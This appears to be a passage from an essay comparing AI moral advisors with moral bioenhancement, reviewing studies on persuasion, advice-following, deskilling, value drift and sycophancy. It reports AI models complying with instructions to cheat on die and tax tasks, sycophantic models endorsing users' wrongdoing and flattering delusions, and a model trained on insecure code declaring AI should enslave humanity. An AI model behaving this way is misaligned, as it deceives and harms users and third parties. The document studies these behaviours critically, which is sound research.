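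Those supporters needed motivation rather than better judgement, and a conversation provided it. Advocates of bioenhancement want drugs to improve motivation, but conversation can help with that too, at least for small acts.

A second team led by the same researcher compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. The AI was still more than three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, however, so they might do better in person.

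It is not clear why the AI won. In the same team's experiments on political opinions, its advantage over coached champion debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. That suggests it usually wins by supplying more information. But information was the least effective way to get petitions signed, so this explanation may not apply to donations.

The chatbot in the lottery was supposed to help people decide, while the chatbots in these experiments were supposed to produce a particular result. A fundraising chatbot may do a great deal of good, but the same instructions would raise money for a worse cause if its name were substituted. The chatbot also has no reason to ask whether a donor can afford to give. None of these experiments tested a Socratic advisor, so they do not show whether questions alone would make anybody give more.

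### Advice people take home

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people acted on a chatbot's advice in the weeks after a conversation. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

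Of the people who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the advice, so the gap of 16 points is a better measure of what the personal conversations added. Even that gap depends on people's own reports. A man who rang his brother, as he had already planned to, could truthfully say he had followed advice to do so.

People's readiness to follow advice did not detectably depend on how much was at stake. More than 60% reported following even the advice that the researchers' software classed as most consequential. Luettgau and colleagues call this a possible miscalibration. It did little harm in their experiment, where a filter removed the very few dangerous suggestions before anybody saw them.

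Following the advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better.

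Well-being is the wrong test of moral enhancement in any case. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to visit a difficult father every Sunday may be a better son but less happy. The more useful finding is that people who want help with their own lives say they act on AI advice. Most of that advice presumably served their own interests, which would make it much easier to follow than advice to give up £40.

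### Co-operation and cheating

In *Chatbot or Humanaut*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) report that advice from either a person or a chatbot made people more co-operative in three economic games, and that human advice had the larger effect. Human advice raised the likelihood of choosing the co-operative option by 14% in the first game, and raised contributions by 19% in the second and 8% in the third. By contrast, neither kind of advisor made people more generous in the lottery.

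The rules of the games explain part of the difference. The appendix to an earlier version, Babin and Chauhan's *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024), describes them. In the first, each of two players can take a safe 50 cents or try for a dollar, which they get only if both try for it. Trying for the dollar requires trust in the other player but no sacrifice. In the second, they pay into a shared fund that grows by half before they divide it equally, so each cent a player puts in costs her a quarter of a cent and gains the other player three-quarters. In the third, one player divides a dollar with somebody who has no say. This is the only game in which the giver loses the full amount she gives, and it showed the smallest increase.

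The advice was about "how best to play", which is not quite moral advice. In at least one version of the experiment, participants chose whether to read advice from a person or from a chatbot. Those who chose a person may have been more co-operative to begin with, which may explain part of the advantage of human advice.

Chatbots can also make people less co-operative. *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both co-operate than if both are selfish. Participants had four minutes to talk to a version of ChatGPT that favoured one choice. Among people who did not know about this bias, only the chatbot that favoured selfishness clearly changed what they did. The chatbots still influenced people's choices when the researchers revealed the bias.

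The chatbots also changed what participants expected the other player to do. A participant might therefore have co-operated because she expected co-operation in return, without caring any more about the other player than before.

Advice to be honest and advice to lie had clearly different effects in an experiment by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023). In *Corrupted by Algorithms*, they asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Participants would earn 50p for each point they reported, although the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of them. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in a group lied. Before reporting, most participants read a short text encouraging either honesty or lying, written by either another person or GPT-J, an early language model.

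| Advice | Average report, AI-written advice | Average report, human-written advice |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| To lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average. Advice to lie made people lie more, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. It made no difference who had written the advice, or whether participants knew who had written it.

The experiment rules out honest advice having as strong an effect as dishonest advice did, but it does not rule out a useful improvement. People without advice exceeded the honest average by only 0.48, so there was little lying to prevent. The confidence interval for the AI's honest advice includes a reduction of 0.28, which would be more than half of that excess.

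It would make sense for dishonest advice to affect behaviour more than honest advice. Participants already know that lying is wrong, so a paragraph repeating it adds little, but advice to lie gives someone who wants the £3 an excuse. Those who read the dishonest advice rated inflating the number as more justifiable (41 on a 100-point scale) than those who read the honest advice did (28). Participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done.

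Good advice sometimes works. The petition and fundraising chatbots persuaded people to do something for others. But they had several minutes of conversation, whereas GPT-J had one paragraph, and they mostly asked people to give up less than an honest person gives up by reporting a die roll of one.

### Giving the job to a machine

An advisor leaves the user to act. When people delegate, a machine acts on their instructions, and they may behave worse without changing their minds. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar die task, with ten rolls and a few cents paid for each. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

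The researchers then had other participants give the job to a simple program. When participants had to specify what the program should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. That share fell to about 50% when they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and to about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from lying without having to lie themselves.

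The dial may exaggerate this effect, because some participants probably assumed that a setting the researchers had provided was legitimate. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die task, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

The AI models, however, followed dishonest instructions much more often than people did. When told to be completely dishonest, about half of the human agents refused, although refusing lost them money, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. In another task, which involved declaring income when the tax on it went to the Red Cross, the models again usually complied with requests to declare nothing. Adding a rule against the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop them. These models are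 old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

Delegation can also lead to better behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect may depend partly on whether people have to commit themselves in advance. A lottery winner who tells her assistant to send £40 to the charity on pay day can no longer forget the donation or spend the money first. If she tells it to "do something sensible with the £97", she may never find out what she would have decided.

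The distinction will matter more as people use the same AI system to discuss a decision and to carry it out. An experiment that tested only advice would miss a system that gave a user excellent advice about her tax return but filled in the form dishonestly when she asked it to lower the bill.

### Stimulation and conversation side by side

Generosity is the only kind of conduct for which both approaches have produced numerical results that look similar. Researchers have tested the effect of brain stimulation on choices about sharing money and the effect of chatbots on charitable giving.

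| Study | Intervention | Measure of generosity | Difference from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gamma-frequency current | Share of choices that were generous | 1 percentage point more than with sham stimulation |
| Maier and colleagues | Chatbot with no instruction to persuade | Share of a £97 prize given | About 5 points less than with no advice, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first petition experiment | Chatbot told to persuade | Share of a small bonus given | 4.9 points more than after a neutral chat |

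These results do not show that persuasion is five times as powerful as electrical stimulation, because one effect is measured in percentage points of choices and the other in percentage points of a prize. Nobody urged the students in the stimulation experiment to be kind, whereas the people in the petition experiment had just spent several minutes with a chatbot that plainly urged them to support a particular organisation. A few of them may also have given to please the researchers.

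If both effects lasted, stimulation might also change a wider range of behaviour than conversation. A current that made someone care more about other people in general might affect how she treated her neighbours as well as how she divided money, while a conversation about nuclear disarmament probably would not. But neither experiment tested generosity on a later day or in a different kind of decision, so this advantage of stimulation is only theoretical.

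A fair comparison would test both routes in one experiment. Researchers could randomly assign each person to real or sham stimulation, followed by a conversation with an advisor or a neutral chat, then give everyone the same £97 decision and a different one a month later. This would show which route had more effect, whether either effect lasted, and whether the two together did more than either alone.

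One obstacle is the number of people needed. In the lottery experiment, individual gifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about £24. If stimulation raised the average gift by £1, about 1% of the prize, researchers would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it from one decision per person. They could run that many chatbot conversations online in a few days, but fitting electrodes to that many people would take years. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by having each of their 44 students choose hundreds of times. That is hard to do with advice, because few people would sit through hundreds of conversations about giving.

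Advice is also hard to compare with drugs because the ReINVEST trial of sertraline counted criminal convictions over a year or more, while none of the experiments on advice measured anything nearly as serious. Evidence that a chatbot can persuade someone to give up 8p does not show that it can prevent domestic violence. To compare their effects on violence, researchers would have to offer an advisor to men with violent convictions and check whether they were still talking to it after a year.

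## Whether people lose moral skill or good motives

An advisor could improve a person's decisions for years and still leave her worse at making them alone. A manager who asks a chatbot about every dispute between her staff might handle those disputes well, but struggle when two employees start shouting at each other in front of a customer and she has no time to consult it. Philosophers call this moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to notice, weigh and settle moral questions through lack of practice. A related worry is that a technology that makes decent people more co-operative might also make selfishness more rewarding, so that decent people become rarer in the population.

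### The deskilling argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised the first worry in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), with automated weapons, new media and social robots as her examples. Landes and colleagues apply it to artificial moral advisors. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People acquire and keep moral skills by practising them.
2. An advisor that settles moral questions for people takes away their practice.
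3. So people who rely on such an advisor become less able to settle moral questions themselves.

Vallor described deskilling as possible but not certain. She thought the same technologies could also help people regain or improve moral skills, although market and cultural forces were not pushing in that direction.

Direct evidence for the conclusion is thin. For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers on how technologies from television to chatbots harm thinking. Of the 584 that reported data, only 21 were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. On moral deskilling, they found mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Their main searches ended in August 2025, but they were looking specifically for harm, so they would probably have found any substantial body of experiments published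 before then.

The first premise is plausible. Vallor holds that moral practice has to happen "under the right conditions and with sufficient opportunity for repetition". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes good moral judgement as closer to perception than to calculation. In this account, which is mainly about soldiers, a virtuous person usually sees what a situation calls for through good character, trained intuitions and experience, and works through rules only when the answer is unclear. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about abilities in general, arguing that people develop them by trying, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. If so, reading a chatbot's verdict on whether to report a colleague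 would not teach anyone much about the next case.

Practice teaches little without feedback. Someone who gets a fraction wrong can look up the right answer. A man who has bullied his staff for twenty years has had plenty of practice at managing people, but his staff are too frightened to tell him how badly he does it. An artificial advisor that told him how his emails sounded might supply that feedback.

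The second premise holds only for people who would otherwise have done the thinking. A lottery winner who would have bought a washing machine without considering anybody else loses no practice by asking a chatbot about her £97, and may gain some. Most moral practice also happens when nobody would consult an advisor, such as when a friend tells a cruel joke and everyone else laughs. An app that people open twice a year for hard decisions would leave nearly all of this practice unchanged, unlike an earpiece that commented all day.

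However, people may not use an advisor only for hard decisions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though they may also have been the people who found the puzzles hardest. The effect of cost still matters for ethics, because asking a chatbot on a phone takes very little money or effort, while a friend eventually gets tired of being asked.

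### Fractions, reading and code

The best evidence that getting help can reduce people's ability to work unaided comes from studies of skills that are easier to score than moral judgement. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions, and the rest worked alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions, any of which they could skip.

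| Final questions, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer questions in all three experiments and skipped significantly more in the first and third. The 17-point gap in the first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but participants with AI who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying GPT-5. Exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, which tested everyone before the AI became available, the gap was six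 points.

Even the smaller gap is large for a fifteen-minute session. But participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the AI. The researchers also tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half of the programmers had access to an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group that had access to AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

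The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. People may learn ethics in a similar way. Someone who has hurt a friend with a tactless remark and had to apologise probably learns more about tact than someone whose chatbot rewrote the message before she sent it. But the friend is hurt in the process, and might have preferred to get the rewritten message.

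### Doctors who used AI for months

These experiments lasted less than two hours, while studies of colonoscopy cover months or years of work by doctors who already had the skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised concern about doctors losing skill after they start using AI. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign procedures at random,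 so a change in the patients might explain part of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The figures for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it and left their unaided skill roughly unchanged, though three of them performed no more than 25 procedures each in the final period.

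A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that the doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and that those who were already good at finding growths got better. These results call for some caution because the research team included developers of the AI system. The evidence on deskilling is inconsistent, as *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes, and does not support a general rule that experts lose a skill when a machine helps them with it.

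### How much of this applies to ethics

The results on persistence may apply best. Deciding whether to move an ageing mother into a care home can take weeks of unpleasant thought, and someone used to getting answers in seconds might settle the question too soon. But people care far more about their mothers than about unpaid fraction problems, so they have a much better reason to keep thinking.

The programming experiment applies mainly to people who are still learning, such as teenagers, new nurses and first-time managers. They might never acquire skills that older colleagues already have. A fifty-year-old who has spent decades deciding when to tell a white lie is more like an experienced colonoscopist. She might get slightly worse at these decisions if she handed them to a chatbot, but she is unlikely to forget why lying is usually wrong.

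Colonoscopy is a useful comparison for noticing, the first step towards moral action, because the doctor has to spot something that is easy to overlook. The AI only marked spots on a screen, and the doctors still examined patients and decided what to do. The reassuring results are therefore much more relevant to an advisor that points out a neglected interest and leaves the rest to the user than to one that delivers a verdict.

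All these tasks also lack a selfish motive to reach the wrong answer, which is one thing that makes ethics difficult. Nobody benefits from getting a fraction wrong, but the lottery winner benefits from concluding that she may keep the money. Part of moral skill is catching oneself making excuses, and none of the studies measured anything like it. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry about young or inexperienced people who use an advisor that gives them answers, but a much more speculative one about everybody else. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not treat the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding even ordinary learning at scale.

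Landes and colleagues think losing moral skill would matter even if the advisor were always available and gave good advice. They say that someone who forgets how to read a map because she uses satellite navigation may gain a more useful skill in exchange, but that nothing could make up for losing the ability to judge morally, because it is part of being human. Vallor says people would be diminished if they were "utterly helpless to act justly and compassionately" without machines.

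This answer will not persuade everyone, because a coat keeps a man just as warm if its donor was following an app's instructions. But there are also more practical reasons to keep the skill. Phones run out of battery, some decisions must be made too quickly to consult an app, and a user with no moral judgement of her own could not tell when the advice had become bad.

### Whether questions could build skill

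Landes and colleagues think a Socratic advisor would avoid deskilling because its users have to do the reasoning. The second fractions experiment gives some indirect support for this. Of the people who had AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final questions. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI.

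Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern when they watched recordings of the programmers. Twelve people who asked the AI for explanations or asked only about concepts were in groups that averaged at least 65% on the quiz. Another twelve, who relied on the AI to write or repair their code, were in groups that averaged below 40%. The best group averaged 86% but contained only two people, who had let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result.

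In both studies, participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for hints may be more curious or more conscientious, and might have done well with any tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, has the same problem. The study uses a pattern in their practice records as a sign of AI use. That pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to practise more instead of less, or the contests may have selected people who learn well.

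The results also suggest only that hints preserved skill, since people who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no help. A moral advisor meant to make its users wiser has to do more than preserve skill, which is possible in principle. Žnidarič and colleagues describe a large meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved students' learning overall, though the results were worse when students used it for a long time or in place of their own thinking.

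Grace Liu and colleagues call the effect of a Socratic AI an important open question, but they expect such designs to be "band-aids" because people can always find an AI that simply gives the answer. This is a serious problem for moral advisors. A tired user deciding whether to lend her brother £500 can close the app that asks what she owes her family and open one that says yes or no. A school could require pupils to use the Socratic version, but adults would have to choose it themselves each time.

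### Drugs that remove temptation

A drug might deskill people differently. If people learn self-control by resisting temptation, a man whose tablets take away the urge to hit somebody gets no practice resisting it. When he stops taking them, the urge comes back and he may be less ready for it than before. Most of the men in the ReINVEST trial of sertraline stopped taking it.

A drug could also help someone develop moral skill. A man who loses his temper every time he is provoked is not practising self-control, because he never succeeds at it. A drug that weakened his anger without removing it could give him his first chance to succeed. The man with ADHD whom Gordon and colleagues describe could use the calmer moments that methylphenidate gives him to learn habits that last after he stops taking it.

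ReINVEST is weak evidence about which is more common. In the second year, when few of the men were still taking tablets regularly, the share with a violent conviction rose by about 12 percentage points in the sertraline group and 11 in the placebo group. If the drug had badly weakened the men's own self-control, the sertraline group should have done noticeably worse than the placebo group after stopping. But sertraline may never have reduced their temptations much, so a drug that worked better could have a larger effect in either direction.

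A person can also lose practice at self-control without losing virtue. On the Aristotelian view that Wood and Rebera describe, a virtuous person does the right thing and feels good about it, without having to fight herself. By that standard, a father who no longer wants to hit his children is better off than one who wants to but refrains, and his children are better off too. But a drug may deal with one temptation and leave others. If a man relies on tablets to control his temper, they may not help him when he wants to gamble the rent money.

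A drug also leaves people more chances to practise their moral skills than an advisor that gives verdicts. A man who takes the drug still has to notice that his wife is upset and work out whether he is to blame.

### An AI that cannot cheat

Deskilling happens within one person, but *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how a population could become more selfish even if no individual's character changed. Its mathematical model concerns AI agents that act for people, not AI advisors.

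In the model, strangers meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each either co-operates or defects. In Ao and Wu's example, both players get 3 if they both co-operate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect if they can. Conditional co-operators get extra satisfaction, worth 3, when both sides co-operate, so they would rather co-operate with a co-operator, for a total of 6, than cheat one for 5. But they would also rather defect than be cheated, and they can't tell who is selfish.

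Suppose a conditional co-operator thinks there is a probability p that the other person will co-operate. Co-operating is then worth 6p to her on average, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, so co-operating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. If only 40% of the population are conditional co-operators, p can't reach 1/2, so without AI they all defect despite their better motives, and everybody earns 1.

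Now each person chooses an AI agent to act for her. The "moral AI" can only co-operate, while the unconstrained AI can co-operate or cheat. Both players see which AI the other has chosen before they act. Anyone who meets a user of the moral AI therefore knows she won't be cheated. A conditional co-operator responds by co-operating, while a selfish person cheats.

Selfish people never choose the moral AI in this version of the model. With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's formula for the proportion of conditional co-operators who adopt it becomes 1 − (1 − x)/(5x), where x is the share of people who are conditional co-operators. If that share is 40%, the proportion is 1 − 0.6/2, or 70%.

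| At 40% conditional co-operators | Share of population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operators with the moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
| Co-operators with the unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| All co-operators | 40% | 1.31 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 2.12 |

A co-operator with the moral AI earns 3 from the 40% of people who share her motives and nothing from the rest, an average of 1.20. A co-operator with the unconstrained AI earns 3 when she meets someone with the moral AI and 1 otherwise. A selfish person earns 5 from the 28% of people who have the moral AI and 1 from everyone else. Once the satisfaction of co-operating is included, both AIs are worth 2.4 to a co-operator, so adoption among co-operators settles at 70%.

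Ao and Wu assume, as is usual in this kind of model, that preferences become more common when they earn people more, so selfishness spreads. As the share of co-operators falls from 40% towards one-sixth, fewer of them find the moral AI worth having. At one-sixth, nobody uses it. Everyone defects and earns 1, as they did before the AI existed, but fewer than half as many people now want to co-operate.

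The arithmetic is right, but on these figures decent people initially gain from such an AI. When they make up 40% of the population, they earn 1.31 with it available and 1 without it, though they fall behind the selfish. By the time their share has fallen to 20%, the gain has disappeared and they earn about 0.98.

Real people also don't inherit their motives according to their incomes. Parents, schools and friends affect whether a child grows up selfish, and a decent person who earns less than her colleague may still raise decent children. The model leaves out reputation and law, and its strangers meet only once, although the fear of meeting again is one of the main things that stop people from cheating. The pressure it describes could exist, but the model doesn't show how strong it would be.

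The result does not depend on the AI being perfect. If players could see each other's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI would be less useful, and the decline would stop at about 21% instead of 17%. If the moral AI let its user do as she liked one time in ten, the decline would continue to about 16%. Users would find this version more attractive because it sometimes let them defect, so they would use it for longer, giving selfish people more time to exploit them.

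### The right to refuse

In the model, people must deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which either person can walk away after seeing the other's AI. If one does, both receive a fixed amount that is less than they would get from mutual co-operation.

This can change the result. Suppose everybody chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has the unconstrained one. A selfish person then has a good reason to choose the moral AI too, because without it he could not do business. Everyone earns 3, the selfish have no advantage, and the share of co-operators stays the same. The selfish people are still just as selfish, but they behave well because they could not find a partner otherwise.

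However, this is only one of the stable outcomes. If the payoff for walking away is 2, for example, selfish people earn more than co-operators in some stable outcomes whenever co-operators make up over a third of the population. If the payoff is 0.5, such outcomes exist whenever the share of co-operators is above one-sixth, and at some lower shares too. Co-operators do not earn more than selfish people in any outcome. The right to refuse can therefore stop co-operators from becoming rarer, but it cannot make them more common.

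The good outcome also requires that people be able to refuse a deal. A shop can drop a supplier whose AI is free to cheat, but a tenant in a crowded city can't easily leave her landlord, so a rule that only the tenant's agent must be honest would mostly benefit the landlord. This is a reason to apply the constraint to both sides of a deal, which a law or a trading platform could do.

### Exploiting people whom a drug has improved

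The same problem could affect moral bioenhancement, as Douglas recognised when he asked whether other people would take advantage of Smith after he took his pill. Streicher and colleagues' example of misplaced empathy for an abuser shows how bad this could be. A drug that made its users kind to everyone, whatever others had done, would put them in the same position as the moral AI's users, especially if others could tell who was taking it.

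A drug that made people enjoy fair co-operation more would be safer for the individual, because she would still defend herself against someone she expected to cheat. But by increasing co-operation, it would also let cheats gain more. In Ao and Wu's model, raising the satisfaction of mutual co-operation from 3 to 5 lowers the share of conditional co-operators needed for them to co-operate without AI from 1/2 to 1/4. If they made up 40% of the population, they could then trust strangers without AI, but if they did, they would earn 1.2 on average, while selfish people would earn 2.6.

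People with better motives need a way to recognise and avoid cheats. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen the sense of justice as well as altruism, and someone with a stronger sense of justice might be quicker to stop dealing with a person who had cheated her. That is a good reason not to enhance altruism alone. An artificial advisor might also help, by asking a generous woman whether her cousin repaid the last loan. A pill couldn't prompt her in this way, though it might give her the courage to ask him about the loan.

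Drugs have one advantage over the process in Ao and Wu's model, because people can stop taking them. The model's co-operators keep their motives for life, so the population changes only as new generations replace old ones. A person who lost her savings to a swindler after a tablet made her more trusting could give it up. If many people did the same, the enhancement would disappear much faster than the model's co-operators do. Treating everybody at once would leave fewer people to exploit others, and the God Machine would stop the worst of them, but both would give up the voluntary choice that makes bioenhancement easiest to defend.

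## Whether the advisor's own values stay put

Value drift is a change in the values that an advisor's advice expresses, either over time or from one conversation to the next. An AI advisor may change within a few months without its user knowing, whereas a packet of sertraline bought in March still contains the same drug in June. Drift can happen when a company releases a new version, when training rewards answers that please whoever judges them, or when the owner's interests influence the advice. It can also happen when a user pushes back, and the advisor may give a different answer ten minutes into a conversation as a result. These causes overlap, since a new version may flatter people more because flattery scored well in training.

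Advice can also change while the values behind it stay much the same. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared models' moral judgements in different languages. The models ranked moral concerns in nearly the same order across languages (an average correlation of 0.88) but were more lenient in Chinese. If a model calls a user's lie "understandable" in one language and "wrong" in another, the difference is in severity, which developers can probably correct more easily than a difference in priorities.

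### New versions under the same name

Companies revise their models several times a year and often keep the name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, explains why a revision can change more than its makers intend. A revision alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine everything the model writes, so an update meant to improve coding could also affect the model's answers about adultery. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then wrote, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

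GPT-5 seems to have changed a great deal within two months of its release in 2025. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a troubled user in 20-turn conversations about topics such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. They scored the replies for bad behaviour, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They compared their October results with results from August for the same 14 opening messages and model name. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

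The reversal is more likely to come from a real change in GPT-5 than from a difference in method, because GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates. But different people ran the two sets of tests, so a difference in method might explain part of it.

Those conversations were about delusions, and there is less evidence about ordinary moral advice. Kaplan cites work by Naser that traced how moral values changed across versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* tested the trustworthiness of three successive generations of four open model families and found that scores changed between generations by much more than chance would explain. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. The judgments of each company's larger, more capable models were further from the American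 average than those of its smaller ones. Someone who pays for a more capable model may therefore get an advisor whose values are less like her neighbours', although this would be an improvement if her neighbours were wrong.

However, a model's moral judgments can stay stable for weeks. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked three models questions about moral dilemmas, then repeated the questions three days to four weeks later. Two Anthropic models gave the same answers 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and an OpenAI model did so 86% of the time. The average position of all three hardly changed. When a chatbot contradicts itself, as ChatGPT did over the trolley problem, the cause may be randomness rather than a new version.

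### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It makes an advisor's apparent values depend on who is asking. The chatbot gave away the whole £97 when researchers asked it directly, but suggested that participants who had plans for the money give away far less. This may have been a mild form of sycophancy.

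Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 messages. Some were general requests for advice, and others mentioned harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The remaining 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong.

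The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all the Reddit posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a question from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

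Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the post's author about half the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, but this counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were less than a quarter of a typical model's replies. The comparison with human advice is better evidence, and Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the replies in other ways.

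They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

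| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after sycophantic rather than disapproving replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like AI | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

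Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

People rated the sycophantic replies, which told them they were right, 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the advisor more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Telling them that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its effect. The word "dependence" in the paper's title slightly overstates this evidence, because the researchers asked people whether they would use the advisor again but did not check whether they did.

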